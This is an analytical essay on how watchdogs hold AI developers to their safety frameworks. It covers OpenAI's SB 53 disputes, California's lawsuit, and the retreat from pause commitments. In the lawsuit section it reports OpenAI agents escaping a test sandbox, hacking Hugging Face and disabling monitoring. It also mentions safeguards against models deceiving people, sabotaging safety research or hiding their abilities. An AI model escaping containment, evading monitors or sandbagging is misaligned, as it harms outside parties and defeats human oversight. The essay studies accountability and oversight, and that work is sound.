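A watchdog has to establish which of a company's documents the law covers before calling a broken promise illegal. The same question will come up under both New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's code of practice, which puts similar obligations on the companies that sign it.

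### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its tests: professional-level hacking challenges, attacks on web applications, and complete operations against a simulated network. OpenAI said that passing all three did not prove the model was High, but that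 the company would treat it as High because it could not rule out that rating. Altman left out this caveat, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune (2026) noted that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model without safeguards.

To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. The Midas Project's complaint was about misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. As Nolan describes it, the framework also requires safeguards to stop a High model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented these before release.

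The system card gives that claim some support. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only asynchronously, so it could detect a problem without being able to stop it. OpenAI concedes in the card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a "Safeguards Report" on the risks of internal use.

OpenAI replied that this model had never needed those safeguards. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that any High model used inside the company required them. The company said it had meant to require them only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy", according to proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts.

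Several critics rejected the first part of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model.

The second part is even weaker. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed it lacked long-range autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, the model would have needed the extra safeguards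 even under OpenAI's own reading of the framework.

None of this establishes that OpenAI broke the law. No court had yet decided how to read an unclear framework under SB 53, and OpenAI had disclosed both the ambiguity and the limits of its tests. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project's allegation also did not produce a documented policy change. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in later versions of the framework, but it made that promise in the system card, before the allegation became public. That clarification would also write the narrower reading into the rules.

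### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next allegation, in September 2026, depended much less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI said there it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

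- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

It would give the model a tier from one to three for each, and every tier had its own safeguards.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards had no tiers and no sections for the four categories. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

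OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and had given Astra the highest cyber rating, "critical". It said the newer document explained how its existing practices met particular legal requirements.

That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, since a "critical" rating tells readers at least as much as a tier would. It doesn't work for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk. OpenAI could still argue that it had assigned tiers without publishing them. A watchdog could then score OpenAI "no" for publishing a tier and "unconfirmed" for assigning one.

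Even if the allegation is right, the fines would be small. OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier across the three releases and four categories. Gallagher gives OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion, so even the larger fine would be less than 0.002 percent of that. An official finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law would probably matter more to the company than the money, particularly because other regulators and private plaintiffs could use the finding.

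### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in early September. He served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

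The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows that Bonta is suing under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and the public nuisance law covers activities that endanger the community. Bonta could probably still cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice. The unfair competition law may also be the more expensive one for OpenAI, because courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, although the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. The nuisance claim does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything.

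The deception claim does depend on what OpenAI told people. According to the complaint, the company repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in "sandboxes", closed environments secure enough to stop a model from getting out and doing damage. The complaint contrasts these assurances with the following facts, several of which come from OpenAI:

- Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.
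- OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's introduction also accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies", which is close to what the Midas Project had alleged. The introduction relies on OpenAI's statements and admissions, similar attacks that OpenAI and third parties later identified, and a warning from current and former employees about losing control of AI. It does not cite the Midas Project or any other watchdog.

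The timing also suggests that the hack prompted the suit. Bonta announced his investigation about seven months after the first Midas Project allegation and before the press reported the second. Neither Boone nor Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, credits a watchdog. The hack involved experimental models rather than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it does not prove the February allegation, although safeguards on internal use should prevent such events.

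OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. The first point may be true, but it is a poor defence to the deception claim, because if OpenAI told the public that its sandboxes were secure and they were not, the statement was false whether or not its competitors had the same problem.

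In a case like this, a state has to prove what the company said, when it said it, and that it was misleading. Watchdogs could help with part of that, because monitors such as the Midas Project's Watchtower already collect dated copies of companies' safety promises. These monitors are much less likely to have evidence of what happened inside the company, which even Bonta found hard to get. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

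The suit may also lead companies to disclose less. Boone notes that the suit uses OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company's lawyers could conclude that such reports are too risky to publish. Watchdogs can make that less likely by giving companies credit for reporting incidents and by criticising silence more harshly than disclosure.

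### A report card on the restructuring agreement

OpenAI's restructuring agreement is well suited to a scorecard because it contains specific, enforceable promises. It left OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new for-profit company. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had pressed for something similar in April 2025, when they used San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to ask Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Their petition did not prompt his investigation, though, because he said in October 2025 that it had lasted a year and a half, which means it began about a year before they wrote.

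In October 2026 the *OpenAI Report Card* assessed the first year. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that campaigns for closer oversight of the company, appears to have made it. The card quotes a letter its makers sent to Bonta in May 2026, and The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that EyesOnOpenAI had written to him about one of the letter's subjects, a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras.

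According to the card, OpenAI met the minimum requirements on control of the board "but not the intent". The agreement gave the Foundation a year to appoint one more director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September. This was about six weeks before the deadline, although the card describes it as "at the last minute". The card's stronger criticism is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, so they have duties to both a charitable mission and investors who want a return. That is a good reason to want a stricter agreement, but OpenAI complied with this one.

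The verdict on safety is harsher. The card says OpenAI "removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since". It says OpenAI has dissolved four teams since the restructuring, but elsewhere it says the four were dissolved over roughly two years and include the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024, about 17 months before it signed the agreement. The mistake makes it easy for OpenAI to dismiss a finding that is partly right, since the card also says the company dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

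The agreement requires the Foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. The card reports that other watchdogs doubt the Foundation has done so, and argues that the year's events support them. This is a reason for concern but does not prove a breach. Bonta could test the claim by asking for the committee's budget, staff list and meeting minutes.

The coalition cannot enforce the agreement, so its scorecard works mainly as a request to someone who can. In May it made a more specific request, in a letter asking Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract, find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, and make the company produce any documents about conflicts of interest. According to the card, OpenAI signed the $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring agreement, and Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the board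 member Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. An official can act on a request for particular documents more easily than on a complaint that OpenAI has ignored the intent of an agreement.

### Investors, customers and staff

Investors have leverage over AI developers because training the largest models costs billions of dollars, but they often want the opposite of what a safety watchdog wants. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. On this view, even a company that starts with good intentions has to behave like any other profit-seeking business to keep its funding. The argument is based on incentives rather than a study of what investors did, but it fits shareholders' weak reaction to missed emissions targets.

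Shareholders who care about safety may not have the votes to act on it. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, *Fortune* reported that month. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. This makes it as hard for shareholders to hold Anthropic to its safety promises as to weaken them. A watchdog would do better to send its findings to the trustees, who can replace directors.

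Public offerings give regulators an occasion to ask questions. According to the report card, ten state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission asking it to look into Altman's business dealings in connection with OpenAI's planned offering. A company that sells shares to the public can also be liable for misleading statements in its prospectus. Watchdogs could therefore compare what a company tells investors about its safety work with what it says on its website, and report any contradictions to the regulator before the sale.

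There is less evidence that customers put pressure on AI developers over safety. Cage-free campaigners can embarrass a hotel chain in front of its guests, and some AI developers say business customers have asked them to be more transparent. But there is little sign that buyers leave developers for breaking their safety frameworks. One reason may be that buyers bear little of the risk. A firm that chooses a coding model benefits from its abilities, while the damage from an escaped agent falls on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face. Large customers, especially governments, could write a developer's safety promises into their contracts. They could then sue over a breach, or stop paying, without proving that anyone was misled.

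Employees know more than any of these groups, and developers compete hard to hire them. But leaving in protest has a mixed record. Jan Leike's resignation did not save his team at OpenAI. Public embarrassment over the company's non-disparagement agreements seems to have worked better, since OpenAI then published its whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy was a much smaller concession, though, than providing the computing power Leike's team had wanted.

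Staff may now have more influence as witnesses. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. They can provide information watchdogs usually lack, such as test dates, the names of the people who approved a release, and internal warnings. A watchdog can help by publishing a precise list of the promises the law covers, so that an engineer who notices a missed test can tell whether it might be illegal.

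Outside assessors may also hear from staff. On the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, and publication of the results. OpenAI must have planned this before the suit, though perhaps not before the investigation. If the assessors can publish their findings without OpenAI's approval, watchdogs will be able to check some of its promises against something other than its own account.

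## When institutions weaken the promise or work to the score

Pressure to keep its promises can also lead an institution to promise less. If it expects a bad score or a lawsuit, it can withdraw the promise, add conditions that excuse breaking it, say less in public, or improve only the item the watchdog measures. Any of these can protect its score while its conduct stays the same or gets worse.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

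Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI had once said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Since April 2025 it has allowed itself to release models with "High" capability if they have adequate safeguards. The two ratings measure different things, so this may be a smaller retreat than it appears. Under the original framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards, while under the new one it rates what a model could do without them. A High model with effective safeguards might have passed the old test too.

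A new clause about competitors more clearly weakens the promise. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

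OpenAI argues that a reckless release elsewhere would make its own safeguards less effective. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a refusal from ChatGPT prevents less harm. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said the clause was a sign of a coming race to the bottom. OpenAI wrote the last condition to prevent one, but having stronger safeguards than the worst developer is a low standard. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and a rival released a model with a score of 10, a company at 80 could drop to 11 and still meet that condition. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent that, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

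The same update removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the removal was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, worried more generally that companies would downgrade risks just as their models were "inching up" on them. A watchdog can check for this by comparing the date of each change with the company's latest test results.

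### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, described levels of safeguards that more capable models would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

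Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that the old promise had an escape clause too. The exceptions grew with each major version:

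| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it had described |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | If another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Unless Anthropic has a clear lead, or every close competitor has strong safety measures |

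The last row applies to models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. It names two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development if it needs to. But if even one careless competitor is close behind, neither situation applies and the promise lapses.

Williams and Freund describe the main change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if others were lax. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead, though existing protections stay in place.

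Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional, though the footnote makes that hard to defend. But according to Williams and Freund, many people seem to have read the pause as binding, and Anthropic failed to correct that impression. A watchdog that had read the footnotes in October 2024 could have marked the promise "conditional" sixteen months before the rewrite.

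Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, its tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Second, governments have been slow to act on safety. Third, one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. For this, Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers SL5, its highest security level, "currently not possible".

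The RAND example concerns the difficulty of reaching SL5, so it does not justify the whole change. Version 3.0 also moved SL4, the next level down, from Anthropic's commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

According to Anthropic (2026), the company decided on 10 February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

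The public still gets some of that explanation. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover some models that only its staff use. The policy also requires a public list of safety goals, though Anthropic says these are not "hard commitments" and grades its own progress. Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the rewrite but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

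In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence saying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so a watchdog cannot score Anthropic against the sentence.

### Whether a lone pause would reduce risk

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The strength of this argument depends on how close the competitors are and how much safety research needs the newest models. It also leaves out how a pause would affect everyone else. Williams and Freund think stopping would be a credible signal of danger and might push governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on would not get the same reaction.

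There was little evidence on either side until August 2026, when OpenAI slowed its own work. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. Under its framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls.

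OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the company's latest models, and a longer delay to its largest planned run. OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

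This shows that a leading developer can stop some of its most important training without its competitors doing the same and still stay near the front. But it is a weak test of Anthropic's argument, because the delay lasted weeks and Anthropic was worried about a pause with no clear end. The two-week pause also can't be credited entirely to the framework, since it followed the attack on Hugging Face.

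Whether OpenAI kept its promise is also debatable. Some Astra work continued after 7 August, while the company was still putting its stricter controls in place. OpenAI could answer that those controls were the safeguards the framework asked for, or that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. A fair mark would be "partly kept". The 2025 framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. If the new version drops the instruction to halt, the 2025 text will be the only evidence that OpenAI ever gave that instruction.

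### The same retreat at Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take additional precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company said its use of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole field applies them. The Future of Life Institute reports that one reviewer thinks Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

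In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could bring Meta's own model below the threshold. The Institute says Meta has since "backslid" on pausing, but its main discussion of the frameworks neither quotes the changed wording nor gives Meta's reason. Of the four companies' retreats, this one is the hardest to check from that discussion.

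The Institute's reviewers called the changes at all four companies a "moving goalpost". One blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The dates do not fit that account well, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both tied their safeguards to competitors' behaviour about a year before Anthropic's version 3.0, though Anthropic's broader escape clause came before either of them. Axios points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes several people who share its concerns. That is a reason to be careful with the reviewers' verdicts, but it does not affect the contents of the documents.

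Promises that depend on what competitors do are hard for a watchdog to handle because each company can cite the others. If four developers each promise to be as careful as the rest, all four can lower their standards without breaking their promises.

### Military use

The same four companies also loosened their restrictions on military work between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its policy's list of banned uses. The company said people still must not use its tools to harm others or develop weapons, but that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, objected that the remaining language was vague and did not make clear how OpenAI would enforce it.

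Later that year Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban, and Anthropic let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. When Google removed its pledge on weapons in 2025, it argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. A reader can accept these policy arguments and still want a record that the companies once promised otherwise.

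Anthropic's narrower promise still limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company gave up a Pentagon contract rather than accept unrestricted use of its model. But when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

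A ban on all military use is easy to score, since any military contract breaks it. A watchdog scoring Anthropic's narrower limit would have to know who decided what during a military operation, and even Amodei did not know what his company's model had done.

### When punishing half the truth produces silence

Goldman and Kahn note that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A company that publishes no report gives critics fewer statements to challenge. In *Greenwash* (2011), the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell explained why a watchdog can make such silence more attractive.

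In the model, a company knows more than the public about its environmental performance and chooses what to reveal. An activist group may investigate and punish it for publicising good results while hiding bad ones. The group does not punish a company that says nothing, because the company might not know its own results.

Suppose a company has run two projects, one that reduced pollution and one that increased it. The public gives 100 points for a reported success and none for a reported failure. If the company says nothing about a project, the public guesses from the company's reputation, giving a well-regarded company 70 points and a poorly regarded one 20. The activists have a 50 percent chance of catching selective reporting, and a company that is caught loses 80 points, so the expected penalty is 40 points.

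| What the company reports | Well-regarded company | Poorly regarded company |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 100 | 100 |
| Only the success, with no activists | 170 | 120 |
| Only the success, with activists | 130 | 80 |
| Nothing | 140 | 40 |

Without activists, both companies report only the success. With them, the poorly regarded company does best by reporting everything, as the activists hoped, but the well-regarded company does best by saying nothing, so the public knows less about it than before. This example keeps the public's guesses fixed, whereas in the full model people also draw conclusions from silence. Lyon and Maxwell still find that the threat of punishment can make some companies less forthcoming, and that companies with good reputations have the most to lose from admitting a failure.

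Some evidence suggests that companies go quiet about climate goals. In 2022 South Pole, a company that sells climate advice and carbon credits, surveyed more than 1,200 businesses and found that nearly a quarter had set science-based emissions targets but did not plan to publicise them beyond the minimum. The survey did not establish that fear of critics was the reason, and South Pole has a commercial interest in the subject. Better evidence is that firms more often quietly dropped their 2020 emissions targets where environmental disclosure was compulsory, though this doesn't isolate the effect of watchdogs.

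### What law schools did for their ranking

An institution can also improve the number a watchdog measures and little else. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), using interviews with administrators and faculty at American law schools. "Reactivity" means that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks the schools every year, using measures such as reputation, spending, students' entrance test scores and graduates' employment.

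Espeland and Sauder describe two ways this happens. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy. The magazine asks academics and lawyers to rate schools, including many they know little about, and the raters can rely on last year's ranking. Applicants also follow the ranking, so a school that drops a few places may attract weaker students and then drop further. Second, a single scale makes very different schools look comparable. A school that trains local public defenders and one that trains corporate lawyers end up a few places apart on the same list, and small differences in their scores look important.

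Schools then moved money and staff towards what the magazine counted. They shifted scholarships from students who needed financial help to applicants with high test scores, and they sent brochures to people who might fill in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates and recording their jobs instead of advising current students.

Some schools went further by putting applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine did not count, or admitting them as transfer students in the second year, when their scores no longer mattered. Others hired their own graduates for short-term jobs so that they would count as employed on the relevant date. These practices improved the schools' test scores and employment figures without requiring any change in teaching.

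*U.S. News* set a fixed standard rather than one based on promises, but the same thing can happen when an institution sets its own target. One of Anthropic's first safety goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met this goal because it had launched the projects. To its credit, it replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. A college that stops revising its rules once it reaches a yellow light may likewise be aiming for the rating rather than free speech.

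Reactivity can be good, since a watchdog exists to make institutions react. If a college deletes an unlawful rule only to improve its rating, its students are still free of the rule. Reactivity becomes a problem when an institution can raise its score more easily than it can improve what the score is meant to measure.

### Making retreat and silence count

When a company withdraws a promise, a watchdog can keep it on the scorecard so that the withdrawal doesn't improve the company's score. For example, it would mark Anthropic's pause commitment "replaced by a weaker one" and give the date and both texts. But companies may then leave promises in their policies and ignore them, which is worse for the public than withdrawing them openly. The watchdog should therefore take off fewer points for a retreat that a company announces and explains than for one that outsiders have to discover.

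The watchdog can publish the record of retreats beside a grade on a fixed standard, so that companies with no pause commitment to weaken, such as DeepSeek, do not benefit from lacking one. FIRE similarly uses its "Warning" rating to tell applicants that a college never promised free speech.

Saved copies are essential even when a company keeps its own archive. Anthropic links to every version of its policy since 2023, which is better than most institutions do. It offers marked-up comparisons for four of the updates but not for version 3.0, the most extensive rewrite, so a watchdog would have to make that comparison itself. Old copies help less when a company reinterprets a rule without editing it, as critics accused OpenAI of doing over GPT-5.3-Codex. A watchdog should therefore also ask what an unclear promise means before anyone has a reason to argue about it.

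To discourage silence, a watchdog has to score it lower than an honestly reported partial failure. In the example of the two projects, suppose the watchdog's reports persuade the public to give the well-regarded company only 35 points for saying nothing about a project. Silence on both is then worth 70 points, reporting only the success is worth 95, and reporting both results is worth 100, so the company does best by reporting both. With a smaller penalty that left silence worth 45 points per project, reporting only the success would be worth 105, more than reporting both. The watchdog has to penalise both silence and selective reporting, while making allowance for a company that explains why it must keep something secret.

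Anthropic is a real example of this rule. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, had left some basic techniques out of other tests, and had not designed one set to establish the safety margin its policy required. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A watchdog that gave the company zero for the late tests would teach its competitors to keep quiet about theirs. A watchdog that read only the new policy would miss both the lapse and the loosening of the rule. A fair watchdog would record the tests as "three days late, reported by the company" and note in a separate entry that the company then doubled the interval.

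None of this prevents an institution from improving only what the watchdog measures. To prevent that, the watchdog has to look at what its measure leaves out and change the rule when institutions start to move things there. *U.S. News* did this in 2009, when it began counting part-time law students' test scores. A watchdog can also check raw records, because some institutions will invent their numbers. In 2012 the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, fined the University of Illinois $250,000 after its law school published false admissions data for several years.

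## Paying for the watchdog and keeping it independent

Saving old policies, checking records and rescoring companies takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments required two people to make 480 scoring decisions each for a single edition. To show institutions how their scores change, a watchdog has to pay for the same work again a year or two later. It also needs protection from people who would prefer a different result, who can include its donors and managers as well as the institutions it scores.

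### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 with no funding or organisational backing. A friend did most of the web development. Stein-Perlman asked readers to help him find an institutional home for the project. When a reader suggested a simpler version for the public, he said it would need criteria that more people would accept, scoring by recognised experts, and the backing of a credible organisation. He expected someone else to make one soon, and later that year the Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its index, with a panel of experts.

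Stein-Perlman's scorecard also lacked good evidence on security. One reader thought Google protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but could not find criteria that would show it from public information.

In 2025 Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he still didn't "feel great about the numbers" and thought of the site mainly as a place to gather information. One reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, and another asked what a score of 37 percent meant. He answered that the numbers were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute. Readers could at least click on a score to see more detail.

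In a notice on the site, Stein-Perlman says that "as of September 2025, I'm no longer maintaining this website", and that he may return to it or hand it to someone else. The notice gives no reason. He now describes his work in an online profile as "researching donation opportunities". The scorecard doesn't cover Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment or anything else that companies have done since he stopped. A larger organisation could have given the job to someone else.

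### Ranking Digital Rights and its hosts

Ranking Digital Rights began with paid staff and a home at New America, a think tank in Washington, but it has still struggled to publish regularly. Some of its most useful work happens out of public view. América Móvil, a Mexican telecommunications company, told Ranking Digital Rights that it valued the chance to review its preliminary scores and discuss possible improvements afterwards. Someone has to be available for those conversations with every company.

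In 2022 the project split its 26-company index into one ranking for internet platforms and another for telecommunications companies. It said that readers had found the combined version too dense and that producing it every year posed "significant resource challenges." In January 2024 the project moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance. In their joint announcement, the two organizations presented the move as a way to work with a wider international coalition.

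Its next platform results came out in April 2025, three years after the last ones. The announcements do not explain the gap, though a shortage of resources and a change of host would both have slowed the work. As a result, the ranking did not reflect X's retreat until more than two years after Elon Musk bought the company, too late for a bad score to influence his first decisions.

The Alliance soon had financial problems of its own. It had hired more staff in late 2024 to assess 2,000 companies in one cycle. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its funding then shrank because of the dismantling of the American foreign aid agency USAID, higher defence spending in Europe, and the effects of both on philanthropy. Forty-nine people left. The Alliance finished its assessments, but its director wrote that the results "did not break through the broader news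 cycle", partly because it had less capacity for communications. The cuts therefore weakened the publicity meant to put pressure on companies.

The Alliance also dissolved the seven teams it had organised its work around. Ranking Digital Rights, which had belonged to the digital technology team, announced in April 2026 that it was independent again. It thanked the Alliance for supporting the move and did not blame the cuts for it, but said that groups like it were under pressure "to lower our standards, to accept corporate funding" or to give up entirely.

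Superbloom Design is now the fiscal sponsor of Ranking Digital Rights, which means it handles money and administration for a project with no legal entity of its own. The International Corporate Accountability Roundtable helps lead the research. Dividing the work makes the project less dependent on one host's finances. Two months after the move was announced, the project published its first telecommunications ranking in four years, *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026), although much of the research must have started before the move.

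### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025 a man came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, with legal papers from OpenAI. OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop its restructuring, and it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the nonprofits that also opposed the plan. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas by October, including the Future of Life Institute.

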